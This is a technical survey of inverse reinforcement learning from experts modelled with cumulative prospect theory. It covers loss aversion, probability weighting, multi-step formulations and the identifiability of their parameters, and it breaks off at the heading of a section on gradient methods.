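# Inverse reinforcement learning from experts modelled with prospect theory

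## What does it mean to learn a reward from an expert who follows prospect theory?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out what someone wants from what they do. An observer records the behaviour of an expert, who may be a person or an artificial agent, and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or step of a task. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a known reward, such as 1 for winning a game of chess and −1 for losing, and trains an agent to collect as much of it as possible. IRL is useful for the many tasks where nobody knows how to write the reward down. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), the largest published application is a Google Maps system that inferred travellers' route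 preferences from 110 million trips.

Nearly all of these methods assume that the expert, apart from random mistakes, picks whatever has the highest expected reward. People facing risk often depart from this in consistent ways. The best-known description of how they do so is cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman set out in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). A small literature asks what reward an expert must have if the expert judges risk as CPT describes. CPT introduces as many as half a dozen unknown parameters into a problem that was already short of information, and it is not at all clear that real people's behaviour contains enough information to determine both these parameters and the reward.

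### Markov decision processes and the return

The standard model of a task that unfolds in steps is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has sets of states s (where the car is, what colour the light shows) and actions a, and transition probabilities p(s′|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means these chances depend only on the present state and action. The reward function r(s,a) gives the payoff at each step. A policy is the expert's rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness.

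Adding up the rewards of one episode gives the return:

G = r(s₀,a₀) + d·r(s₁,a₁) + d²·r(s₂,a₂) + …

The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Chance enters through the transitions, so the same policy can bring a high return on one occasion and a low one on the next. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore defines the return as a random variable. Prospect theory concerns how a person judges the whole spread of such a variable, whereas most IRL methods keep only its mean. That mean appears in the action value Q(s,a), the expected return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards, which satisfies the Bellman equation:

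Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + d · Σ p(s′|s,a) · max Q(s′,a′)

The sum is over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions available in each. The equation weights each future by its true probability and does not otherwise account for the spread of outcomes.

Researchers often keep the search manageable by writing the reward as a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a) = ω₁φ₁(s,a) + ω₂φ₂(s,a) + …. For a driver, the features φ might be speed, the gap to the car ahead and whether the car has run a red light. The observer can measure the features and wants to learn the weights ω.

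### The softmax rule and its neutrality towards risk

If the expert always took the action with the highest Q, a single slip in the recordings would rule out the true reward. Most methods therefore let the expert err, and the usual device is the softmax rule:

P(a|s) = exp(η·Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(η·Q(s,b))

Here the sum runs over all available actions b, and η is the choice precision. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that the expert acts at random when the precision is zero, and that the expert's policy becomes the optimal one as the precision grows without limit. Rawat and Rust derive the same formula from an older idea in economics, in which the expert adds a private random shock to the value of each action and picks the action with the largest total. If the shocks follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, an outside observer sees exactly softmax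 probabilities, with η equal to one over the scale of the shocks.

The likelihood of the demonstrations is the product of the probabilities of all the recorded actions, and the observer looks for the ω that maximises it. Two versions of this method are common. Bayesian IRL, from 2007, uses the Q defined above and computes a probability distribution over rewards. Maximum causal entropy IRL, from 2010, finds the most random policy that matches the expert's average feature totals. This also leads to a softmax rule, but with a smoothed maximum inside the Bellman equation. Neither version gives a unique answer without further assumptions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that infinitely many reward functions could explain the same behaviour.

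Both versions average over next states with the true probabilities, and this makes the expert risk-neutral. Take a single choice between options A and B, where A has the lower expected reward. The softmax rule gives

P(A) / P(B) = exp(η·[Q(A) − Q(B)]).

The difference in brackets is negative and η is at least zero, so the ratio never exceeds 1. Making the expert noisier raises the share of A towards one half but never above it, so noise can explain inconsistent choices but not a steady preference for the option with the lower expected reward. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, make this point about robots that predict human partners. If most people prefer the option with the lower expected reward, a robot using this model can at best predict an even split.

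Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) observed in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* that inverse reinforcement learning typically assumed people were risk-neutral. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, found that most models still did. The first maximum entropy method, from 2008, is an exception. Its entropy includes the randomness of the environment as well as that of the policy, and Rawat and Rust note that this biases it towards risk-seeking when transitions are uncertain. The bias is a by-product of the mathematics and is unrelated to how people judge risk.

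### Cumulative prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky published the first version of prospect theory in 1979. The 1992 version keeps the main ideas but changes how it uses probabilities. It has three components.

The first is a reference point x₀, often the status quo. People judge an outcome x by its distance from x₀, as a gain or a loss, and pay less attention to the total they end up with. Tversky and Kahneman place the choice of x₀ in a "framing" phase before evaluation, and say that no formal theory of framing exists. The observer must therefore also guess or estimate x₀.

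The second is the subjective value function v, which turns gains and losses into felt value:

v(x) = (x − x₀)^α  if x ≥ x₀

v(x) = −λ·(x₀ − x)^β  if x < x₀

When the exponents α and β are below 1, each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. Loss aversion λ scales the losses, and if α and β are equal, a λ above 1 makes a loss weigh more than a gain of the same size.

The third is the probability weighting function w, with one exponent for gains and another for losses:

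w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

w⁻(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

At an exponent of 1, both functions return p unchanged. At the values Tversky and Kahneman estimated, they inflate small probabilities and deflate moderate and large ones. For gains, a chance of 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.19 and a chance of 0.9 gets about 0.71. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), anyone who fits the formula by computer must keep γ above 0.279, because otherwise w does not always rise with p, and a better chance of a prize can get less weight than a worse one.

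The 1979 theory applied w to the probability of each outcome separately. The 1992 theory is called "cumulative" because it applies w to cumulative probabilities and uses the differences as decision weights. For gains, the decision weight of an outcome is w⁺(the chance of this outcome or a better one) minus w⁺(the chance of a strictly better one). For losses, it is w⁻(the chance of this outcome or a worse one) minus w⁻(the chance of a strictly worse one). The value of the gamble is the sum of each v(x) times its decision weight.

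Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the rule with a die. If it shows an even number the player receives that many dollars, and if it shows an odd number the player pays that many. Putting their median estimates into the formulas gives these weights:

| Outcome in dollars | Probability | Decision weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 0.167 | w⁺(1/6) | 0.239 |
| +4 | 0.167 | w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6) | 0.097 |
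| +2 | 0.167 | w⁺(1/2) − w⁺(1/3) | 0.085 |
| −1 | 0.167 | w⁻(1/2) − w⁻(1/3) | 0.105 |
| −3 | 0.167 | w⁻(1/3) − w⁻(1/6) | 0.119 |
| −5 | 0.167 | w⁻(1/6) | 0.231 |

All six outcomes are equally likely, but the best and worst get roughly twice the weight or more of the other gains and losses, respectively. The game pays 50 cents on average, but its CPT value is about −1.4, so a player with these parameters declines it.

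The old method would have given each of the three gains a weight of 0.239, for a total of 0.72 on an event with a probability of one half. Such errors let the 1979 formula rank one gamble above another that was at least as good in every respect, and taking differences removes the problem. In a gamble with only gains or only losses, the weights now add up to 1. In a mixed gamble they may not, because w⁺ and w⁻ are separate functions; for the die they add up to about 0.87. Kwon and colleagues divide by the total to make the weights sum to 1. Their formula therefore differs slightly from the 1992 one for mixed gambles, and estimates from the two are not strictly interchangeable.

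### The 1992 estimates

Nearly everyone uses the parameter values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions. A computer showed a gamble next to seven sure amounts, and the student compared the gamble with each of them. The student then did the same with seven more closely spaced amounts, and Tversky and Kahneman used the answers to estimate the sure amount that the student found as good as the gamble. With 28 gambles over gains and 28 over losses, each student made 784 comparisons, not counting some repeats and eight further problems on loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the model to each student separately and reported median values of α = 0.88, β = 0.88, λ = 2.25, γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69.

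The general pattern is better established than these exact figures. When the probability was at least 0.5, 88% of choices over gains were risk-averse and 87% of choices over losses were risk-seeking. When it was 0.1 or less, the attitudes reversed, with 78% of choices over gains risk-seeking and 80% of choices over losses risk-averse. Papers that use the theory sometimes oversimplify this pattern. Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, describe people as risk-seeking for gains and risk-averse for losses, which matches these results only when probabilities are small.

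Tversky and Kahneman were wary of the point estimates. They called estimating such a model "problematic", because a flexible version has too many parameters per person, while a fixed formula makes it impossible to test the theory separately from the formula. When students valued the same gamble again in a later session, the correlation between their two valuations averaged only 0.55. The weighting formula fitted well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, but people may greatly overweight a much smaller probability, such as the chance of a crash on an ordinary drive, or ignore it altogether.

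The five medians together need not describe any one person, though each may describe its own parameter well enough. In one of the extra problems, the median student wanted a chance of winning 202 dollars to offset an equal chance of losing 100, but the formula with all five medians gives 274. The parameter λ also differs from the ratio of gain to loss that a person will accept, because the exponents and the two weighting functions affect that ratio too. The size of λ remains in dispute. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) cites both a 2024 meta-analysis of loss-aversion estimates and a re-analysis entitled "Loss aversion is not robust".

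### One hundred dollars, or probably 130

Kwon and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two models with a simple choice between 100 dollars for sure and 130 dollars with probability 0.8. The gamble is worth 104 dollars on average, so a risk-neutral expert should lean towards it, but people tend to take the sure 100 dollars.

With x₀ = 0 and the 1992 medians, the sure sum has a felt value of 100^0.88, or about 57.5. The prize of 130 has a felt value of about 72.5, and w⁺(0.8) is about 0.61, so the gamble is worth about 44.0 and the CPT expert prefers the sure sum. Under the softmax rule with η = 0.1, chosen only for illustration, the risk-neutral expert takes the sure sum 40% of the time and the CPT expert takes it 79% of the time.

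The reversal comes from probability weighting (γ), and the curvature of the value function (α) only adds to it. With curvature alone and the true probability of 0.8, the gamble would have a felt value of 58.0, still slightly above that of the sure sum. With probability weighting alone and felt value equal to dollars, the gamble would be worth 79, against 100 for the sure sum. Loss aversion plays no part, since neither option contains a loss.

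That last remark depends on the reference point. Suppose the person already thinks of the 100 dollars as theirs, so that x₀ = 100. The sure option is now worth zero, and the gamble, a likely gain of 30 against a possible loss of 100, is worth about −21. The person makes the same choice with a stronger preference for safety, but λ now explains much of that preference. An observer who sees only the choice cannot tell which reference point the person used.

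A risk-neutral model can still explain this choice, because the reward in IRL is unknown and the observer may conclude that 130 dollars is not worth much more to this person than 100. If the reward for 130 dollars is less than 1.25 times the reward for 100, and receiving nothing has zero reward, then the sure sum has the higher expected reward. Lazzati and Metelli object that the reward then has to represent both the task and the attitude to risk, which makes it harder to interpret and to apply to a new situation.

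Choosing different rewards for the sums of money also stops working when the odds change. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a choice between a 25% chance of 100 dollars and a 20% chance of 130. Whatever rewards the observer assigns to the three sums, the difference in expected reward is a quarter of what it was and has the same sign, so a risk-neutral expert who preferred the 100 before must still prefer it. The CPT expert switches to the 130, because the chance of 100 is now worth about 16.7 and the chance of 130 about 18.9. Economists call this switch the common ratio effect, and Tversky and Kahneman count it among the major violations of expected utility theory that experiments have found both with and without real money at stake. A reward function can reproduce some attitudes to risk, but it cannot reproduce the effect of distorted probabilities across different odds.

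### The inverse problem and its unknowns

Replacing Q in the softmax rule with the CPT value of each action gives an expert who is both noisy and sensitive to risk. The inverse problem is to take the demonstrations, the features and the transition probabilities and find

ω, x₀, α, β, λ, γ, δ and η.

Ordinary IRL estimates ω and sometimes η. In a multi-step task, the modeller must also decide whether the expert applies CPT at every step or once to the whole return, since the two generally lead to different behaviour.

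Learning a reward from an expert who follows prospect theory is harder than what Tversky and Kahneman did, though the shared formulas tend to hide this. They knew x, an amount of money shown on the screen, and had to estimate only people's attitude towards it. In IRL, x is a reward or a return, so v transforms a quantity that the observer is still trying to estimate. Lazzati and Metelli separate three problems: learning the attitude to risk when the reward is known, learning the reward when the attitude is known, and learning both. They call the third the most challenging and solve the first, using a plain utility function instead of full CPT.

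The papers use the same Greek letters for different things, so the first column below gives the meaning each symbol has from here on.

| Symbol | Meaning | 1992 median | Kwon and colleagues | Tian and colleagues | Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω | reward weights | money, known | reward given | ω | reward given |
| x₀ | reference point | 0, assumed | 0 | x⁰, set to 0 | y₀ |
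| α, β | curvature for gains, losses | 0.88, 0.88 | α, β | α, β | ζ₊, ζ₋ |
| λ | loss aversion | 2.25 | λ | λ | k₋ relative to k₊ |
| γ, δ | probability weighting for gains, losses | 0.61, 0.69 | γ, δ | γ, δ | no such exponents |
| η | choice precision | none | θ | β, set to 1 | β |
| d | discount factor | none | γ | γ̃ | γ |

Some of the clashes occur within a single paper. Tian and colleagues use β for both the curvature for losses and the choice precision, and Kwon and colleagues use γ for both a weighting exponent and the discount factor. Ratliff and Mazumdar use λ for the strength of a different attitude to risk, based on an exponential function, and η for the step size of their fitting algorithm. Rawat and Rust use β for the discount factor.

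### Identifiable and recoverable

An observer can fail to learn one of these unknowns because it is not identifiable or because it is not recoverable, and the two problems have different remedies. A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. It is recoverable if the observer can estimate it accurately enough to use from the available data.

Suppose the expert chooses between 100 dollars and the gamble a million times, and takes the sure sum 79% of the time. With x₀ at zero and α at 0.88, that share fits γ = 0.61 and η = 0.10. It fits γ = 0.70 and η = 0.16 just as well, because milder distortion combined with less random choices produces the same percentage. The parameters λ, β and δ don't enter the calculation, so these data can't be used to estimate them. Repeating the same choice another million times would not solve either problem. That takes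 different data, with other odds, other prizes and some losses.

Whether the parameters can be recovered in practice depends on how many choices the expert makes and how noisy those choices are. A well-designed set of choices might fix every parameter with unlimited data and still leave a wide range of values open after thirty noisy answers from one participant. Kwon and colleagues warn that a robot with too little data could overfit the extra parameters of the CPT model. Researchers can check recoverability directly with a parameter recovery test, in which they pick parameter values, simulate an expert who has them, generate as many choices as a real person would supply, and see whether the fitting method returns the original values. Good predictions cannot replace this test, since the two settings of γ and η above predict the million choices equally well and at least one of them is wrong.

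## How does such an expert act over many steps?

An inverse method scores candidate parameters by how well they predict the recorded actions, so it must first compute what an expert with those parameters would do. For a risk-neutral expert, the Bellman equation gives the action values Q, and the softmax rule turns them into probabilities. CPT has no such equation, because Tversky and Kahneman described single choices between gambles. Researchers have since extended the theory to multi-step tasks in three ways. The expert may judge the total return of an episode, judge the future again at every step, or react to differences between what happens and what the expert expected.

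### Judging the whole return

The most direct approach treats a complete episode as one gamble and applies CPT once, to the distribution of the return G:

C(G) = ∫₀^∞ w⁺(P(v⁺(G) > z)) dz − ∫₀^∞ w⁻(P(v⁻(G) > z)) dz

Here v⁺(G) is the felt value of G when G is a gain and zero otherwise, and v⁻(G) is the size of the felt value when G is a loss. If the number of possible returns is finite, the formula reduces to the sum used for the die game, in which each felt value is multiplied by its decision weight. Such an expert cares about the return of the whole episode, not about which sequence of rewards produced it. Prashanth L.A., Jie and colleagues (2016) introduced this objective in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, which they believed was the first work to combine the two fields.

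*Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to picture. Each policy leads to a set of final outcomes with known probabilities, which are valued together as a single gamble. The CPT value of the task is the highest value that policies can reach or approach.

In the paper's example, a person finds a betting coupon. The safe bet pays 20 euros with probability 0.95. The risky bet costs 5 euros extra and leaves the person 50 euros up with probability 0.51, level with probability 0.05 and 5 euros down with probability 0.44. With the 1992 parameters, the safe bet is worth 11.07 and the risky one 10.19, so a person with one coupon chooses the safe bet. With two coupons, one bet of each kind is worth the most, at 21.99, compared with 21.79 for two safe bets and 21.18 for two risky ones.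 The attractiveness of a bet therefore depends on what else will happen in the episode.

This dependence rules out a Bellman equation. Such an equation works for ordinary averages because the average over a tree of possibilities is the average of its branches' averages. But a decision weight depends on how an outcome ranks among all the outcomes of the episode, including those on branches the expert never enters, so the best action in a state can't be found from what follows that state alone.

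### Judging every step

The nested approach gives up the single judgement of the whole and keeps the recursion. It replaces the expectation in the Bellman equation with the CPT value C:

V(s) = max over a of C[ r(s,a) + d·V(s′) ]

V(s) is the value of being in state s. The expert treats each step as a gamble over the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. These values satisfy a Bellman recursion by construction, and they give the action values that the softmax rule needs. Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, use costs instead of rewards and learn such values by trial and error. Tian and colleagues extend this nested valuation to two-player games.

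The recursion feeds felt value back into v. Suppose the expert loses 1 at every step forever, with no chance involved, d = 0.9, and the 1992 values of λ, α and β. The return is −10, and an expert who judges the whole return feels it as about −17. But the nested value settles at about −405, because each step applies loss aversion to a future that later steps have already scaled up. A λ estimated from single gambles therefore can't be used unchanged in a nested model.

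The same effect matters for convergence. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that their procedure converges if the update is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the difference between any two estimates by at least a fixed factor. They give conditions on v and w that they say make the update a contraction. With the full 1992 v, it may not be one. For example, around a loss of 10, a difference of 1 in the estimated future grows to about 1.35 after one update.

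Ramasubramanian and colleagues' equation and algorithm also differ in which probabilities the expert distorts. The equation averages over next states with their true probabilities and then applies CPT, which leaves only the randomness of the immediate cost to distort. If costs are fixed numbers, as they are in much of IRL, the equation contains no probability weighting. The algorithm instead draws many samples of the same action from the same state, sorts them by cost plus future value, and applies the decision weights to the sorted list, so it distorts the probabilities of the next states too. This repeated sampling is easy in a simulator but rarely possible elsewhere.

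Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested CPT-SARSA and CPT-Actor-Critic on grids where an agent must reach a goal past obstacles and each move goes as intended with probability 0.9. An ordinary cell has a cost of 1, and the four obstacles in the larger grid have costs of 10, 20, 30 and 40. Over 100 runs, CPT-SARSA hit the lowest-cost obstacle an average of 0.01 times per run, CPT-Actor-Critic 1.87 times, and a risk-neutral Q-learning agent 29.82 times. A competent risk-neutral agent would be unlikely to hit that obstacle thirty times in one run, so the Q-learning agent had probably not finished learning. Because every cost was positive and the formulas contained no λ, the experiment avoided the convergence problem but did not test loss aversion. Ramasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the CPT agents behave more like people, but the experiment had no human participants.

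### Reacting to surprises

Q-learning is a standard way of learning action values from experience. After each step the agent compares its old estimate with the reward it received plus the discounted value of the new state. The gap is the temporal-difference error, and the agent moves its estimate by a fraction κ of it. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, pass the error through v first:

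Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + κ · v( r + d·max Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a) )

With the acceptance level (the average felt surprise at which an estimate counts as right) set to zero, learning settles where felt surprises cancel out:

Σ p(s′|s,a) · v( r + d·max Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a) ) = 0

This is a Bellman-type equation, since Q depends only on the next reward and the next state's values. The reference point is the expert's current expectation, which varies by state and action. A sure loss of 1 per step now has a value of exactly −10, because the expert fully expects it and there is no surprise for λ to act on. Shen and colleagues prove that the learning rule converges, and they report that it fitted people's choices in a sequential investment task significantly better than the risk-neutral version. Ratliff and Mazumdar build their inverse method on the same idea.

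The equation has no function w, but v alone makes the expert act as if probabilities were distorted. Shen and colleagues define the implied weight of the better of two outcomes by asking how far the expert's valuation lies between the worse and the better one. If α and β are equal, their definition works out as

w(p) = 1 / ( 1 + [λ(1 − p)/p]^(1/α) ).

With λ = 2.25 and α = 0.88, a chance of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.03 and a chance of 0.9 gets 0.83. Both weights are below the actual probabilities, so the expert is pessimistic even about small chances, which people overweight in the 1992 theory. Shen and colleagues get overweighting of small probabilities and underweighting of large ones by setting the exponents to 2 and λ to 2. This gives weights of 0.19 and 0.68, close to the 0.19 and 0.71 of the 1992 formula for gains. But with an exponent of 2, each further dollar of surprise counts for more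 than the last, whereas in prospect theory it counts for less. An expert of this kind with equal exponents can have prospect theory's curvature or its probability weighting, but not both. Shen and colleagues liken the pattern from exponents below 1 to prospect theory's weighting of losses, but that comparison seems mistaken because the 1992 function for losses also overweights small probabilities.

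### One game, different plans

A two-stage game shows how far the approaches can diverge. In the first stage, the game ends with nothing with probability 0.75, and the expert reaches the second stage with probability 0.25. There the expert chooses between 100 dollars for sure and 130 dollars with probability 0.8. We set x₀ = 0 and d = 1, and give the other parameters their 1992 values. Numbers can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the rows use different scales.

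| The expert judges | Plan to take the 100 | Plan to gamble on 130 | Better plan at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole return | 16.7 | 18.9 | gamble |
| every step (nested) | 10.3 | 8.1 | take the 100 |
| surprises | 10.2 | 8.8 | take the 100 |

The whole-return expert compares a 25% chance of 100 with a 20% chance of 130 and chooses the gamble on 130, as in the common ratio effect. The nested expert works backwards from the second stage, where it values the sure 100 at 57.5 and the gamble at 44.0. The first stage then reduces both values but cannot change their order. The surprise-driven expert also works backwards.

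Now suppose the whole-return expert gets through the first stage and reconsiders. The chance of an early end is gone, so the expert now values the sure 100 more than the gamble, abandons the plan and takes the 100. This is called time inconsistency. The plan that looked best at the start no longer looks best partway through, even though it allowed for everything the expert has learned since. A nested expert avoids this by valuing each future choice the way it will when it reaches that choice.

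A modeller who chooses the whole-return approach must therefore say whether the expert sticks to the first plan or keeps replanning. In this game, these two kinds of expert would give opposite demonstrations even with identical parameters. Brihaye and colleagues call their own definition "static" because it fixes a complete policy in advance, and they leave a dynamic version to future work. They also consider it open whether the nested recursion matches either standard way of extending such theories over time.

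### Why the best plan may be random and need a memory

A risk-neutral expert in a Markov decision process never needs to choose actions at random or to know more than the current state (and, if the task has a deadline, the time left). The whole-return expert may need to randomise, and may also need information about earlier steps that the current state doesn't contain.

Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, use a choice between two actions to prove that randomising can help. A pays 1 for sure, and B pays 1.5 or nothing with equal chances. Felt value equals reward, and w is a made-up probability weighting function that rises steeply to 0.5 at a probability of 0.1 and more gently after that. Always choosing A is worth 1, always choosing B is worth about 1.08, and choosing B one time in five is worth about 1.19. This mixture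 does better because it gives the top prize a probability of 0.1, which w inflates to 0.5, and leaves only a 0.1 chance of nothing.

The effect doesn't depend on an artificial w. In an example by Brihaye and colleagues, the expert first faces a 1/6 chance of ending with nothing. If it continues, it chooses between a sure 2 and a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. With the 1992 functions, always taking the sure 2 and always gambling are each worth about 1.17, while gambling 30% of the time is worth about 1.25.

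Memory matters because v and w act on the total, so the appeal of a gamble depends on what the expert has already won or lost. In a second example by Lepel and Barakat, a coin toss first gives 1 or nothing, and the expert then chooses between a sure 1 and an even chance of 2 or nothing. If the expert ignores the first result, the best policy is to gamble 40% of the time, which has a value of about 0.616. An expert who remembers the result can raise this to about 0.625 by gambling 40% of the time after a win and always taking the sure 1 after a miss. The felt values come from an exponential function, one of the few kinds for which memory doesn't help without probability weighting, so the gain must come from w.

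Brihaye and colleagues prove that randomised policies without memory are enough for tasks that pay a reward only on reaching a final state, and for tasks judged by their long-run average reward. Where rewards accumulate along the way, a modeller can add the running total to the state, so that the state holds the needed memory. This enlarges the state space, because each state needs a separate copy for every total the expert could have on arriving there.

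### Algorithms for the whole return

Without a Bellman equation, most methods search directly over policies with adjustable parameters θ. Prashanth L.A. and colleagues first consider how to evaluate one policy. They simulate n episodes, sort the returns, and weight each by the difference in w between neighbouring ranks. If w has a bounded slope (is Lipschitz continuous), the number of episodes needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε², the usual rate for averages. They note that the functions that fit people well don't meet this condition; the 1992 w, for example, is infinitely steep at probabilities of 0 and 1. Their weaker guarantee for such functions gives a rate of 1/ε^(2/0.61), or about 1/ε^3.3, when γ = 0.61. Halving the error may then take almost ten times as many episodes, rather than four times as many.

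Prashanth L.A. and colleagues improve the policy with simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). They nudge all the parameters at once in a random direction and then in the opposite one, estimate the CPT value at both points, and step towards the better. Because the estimates are biased, the batches of episodes must grow as the nudges shrink, and convergence is guaranteed only in the limit. In a simulation of traffic lights, where returns were delays saved relative to a fixed timetable, the CPT value of their controller clustered around 27, compared with around −236 for a controller trained on plain averages and around −101 for one that used v without w. The controller trained on the CPT value would be expected to score best on it, and the simulation does not test whether real drivers value delays this way.

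Lepel and Barakat replace the random nudges with an exact formula for the gradient of C with respect to θ. Writing π for the policy and h for everything that has happened so far,

∇C = E[ c(G) · Σ ∇ log π(a|h) ].

The sum runs over the steps of an episode. In ordinary policy gradient methods c(G) is just the return, so that actions in high-return episodes become more likely. Here, for a gain,

c(G) = ∫₀^{v⁺(G)} w⁺′(P(v⁺ > z)) dz,

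where w⁺′ is the slope of w⁺ and P is taken over all the episodes that the policy might produce. An episode earns more credit if its return lies in a range where w is steep. Losses have a matching term with a minus sign. The formula works for policies with memory, and in tests on grids of up to nine by nine cells the resulting algorithm coped better with larger grids than SPSA did.

The theorem requires a Lipschitz w, which again excludes the 1992 function, and Lepel and Barakat use piecewise linear weighting functions in several experiments. They state that the number of episodes needed for an accurate gradient grows only logarithmically with the number of policy parameters, and that the algorithm converges to points where the gradient is zero, which need not be the best policy. The printed proofs have a gap because they treat the estimate as the average of c(G) multiplied by a separate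 average of the gradient terms, which tends to zero under any policy. The theorem requires the average of the products, and using it in the proofs would probably restore similar guarantees.

Brihaye and colleagues' algorithm is the only one here designed to come within a chosen distance of the true optimum. Every policy corresponds to a list of probabilities, one for each of the k possible outcomes, and these lists form a solid shape with flat sides. The algorithm computes this shape, divides the space into small cubes, computes the CPT value at one point in each cube that meets the shape, and keeps the best point. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the task but exponential in k, although evaluating a fixed policy takes only polynomial time. The error bound again assumes that w is Lipschitz, and the algorithm would need a finer grid for the 1992 function. Brihaye and colleagues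 had not yet implemented it.

### What this costs an inverse method

To compute the likelihood of the demonstrations, the observer needs the probability of every recorded action under each candidate setting of the parameters. One reward weight and the six CPT parameters, at only five values each, give 78,125 settings, and the observer must solve for a policy under each one. More efficient searches try fewer settings but still solve the forward problem at every step. For a nested or surprise-driven expert, each solution is a recursion much like the ordinary one. For a whole-return expert, it is a search over policies that can get stuck at a poor local optimum. The observer may then reject the right parameters because the solver failed to find the behaviour they imply.

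Modelling the expert's memory adds to the computation. The expert's choice depends on the running total, which depends on the unknown reward weights ω, so the enlarged state space has to be rebuilt for each candidate ω. When the reward is a weighted sum of continuous features such as speed and distance, almost every path has a different total. The number of outcomes k then becomes very large, and so does the running time of the only algorithm with a guarantee of global accuracy.

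Randomisation is also a problem because, under the softmax rule, inconsistent choices count as errors, modelled through the choice precision η. In Lepel and Barakat's example, the expert chooses B one time in five without making any errors, but an observer using the softmax rule would conclude that the expert prefers A and chooses B by mistake 20% of the time. It is also unclear how to add real errors to the model, since a whole-return expert has no action values Q to put into the softmax rule. The modeller could apply softmax to complete policies or let the expert re-evaluate the rest of the episode before every action, but these two assumptions about the expert would generally lead to different estimates from the same demonstrations.

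## Can loss aversion be fitted when the reward is already known?

Ratliff and Mazumdar's inverse method, which assumes a surprise-driven expert, addresses an easier version of the problem because the observer already knows the reward function and the transition probabilities and only has to find the shape of v. If loss aversion cannot be recovered under these conditions, it is unlikely to be recoverable when the reward is also unknown.

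Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues presented the first version of this work, *Gradient–Based Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, at a conference in December 2017. A longer manuscript followed, and then a shorter journal article in 2019. The theory is much the same in every version, but the experiments differ.

### From a guess at v to a predicted choice

Ratliff and Mazumdar keep the 1992 form of v but multiply gains by a coefficient k₊ and losses by a coefficient k₋. Setting k₊ to 1 turns k₋ into the loss aversion λ. As in Shen and colleagues' model, the expert applies v to the temporal-difference error, here written y, and the action values settle where the average felt surprise equals the acceptance level v₀:

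Σ p(s′|s,a) · v(y) = v₀

The method assumes that the expert has finished learning, so these values have settled, and that the expert chooses by the softmax rule. v₀ and x₀ are zero in all the experiments.

In a simple example, an expert can accept an even chance of winning or losing 1, or refuse and get nothing, with no later steps. Both exponents are 1, with k₊ = 1 and k₋ = 2. If the gamble has value Q, a win is a surprise of 1 − Q and a loss is a surprise of −(1 + Q). The felt surprises cancel when 1 − Q = 2(1 + Q), so Q = −1/3. With a choice precision η of 4, the expert accepts the gamble about 21% of the time. If k₋ were 3, Q would be −1/2 and the expert would accept about 12% of the time. The observer infers k₋ from how often the expert accepts.

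### Removing the infinite slope

For longer tasks, the observer has to compute Q by iteration, repeatedly adding to each value a fraction κ of its average felt surprise. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that this converges if κ is no larger than 1/L, where L is the steepest slope of v. But when a prospect-theory exponent is below 1, as it usually is for people, the slope of v grows without limit as the surprise shrinks towards zero, so the proof doesn't cover any positive κ.

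Their remedy is to shift the curve by a small constant ε, so that the steepest part is cut off. For gains the new function is

v(y) = k₊·(y − x₀ + ε)^α − k₊·ε^α,

and the formula for losses is its mirror image with k₋ and β. With both coefficients at 1, both exponents at 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the steepest slope is 5, and κ can be as large as 0.2. Ratliff and Mazumdar present this "ℓ-prospect" function as new, but Shen and colleagues had already suggested the same offset in an appendix, along with the alternative of a straight line near zero, which they used in their own fits. Mazumdar and colleagues used a logarithmic curve of similar shape in the conference version.

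The offset changes the function's values but not the direction in which it curves, so Ratliff and Mazumdar's statement that the modified function has the same risk sensitivity as the original with the same parameters is only partly true. With the settings above, a gain of 1 has a felt value of 0.90 instead of 1, and a gain of 0.1 has one of 0.23 instead of 0.32. Many rewards in their test environment are 0.1, so exponents fitted with the modified function are not quite interchangeable with those of the original.

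A smaller gap is that the theorems assume v has a continuous slope, which loss aversion can violate. If the exponents are equal and k₋ is twice k₊, the slope still jumps by a factor of two at the reference point. This probably does little harm in practice, because the jump affects only surprises of exactly zero.

### Following the gradient

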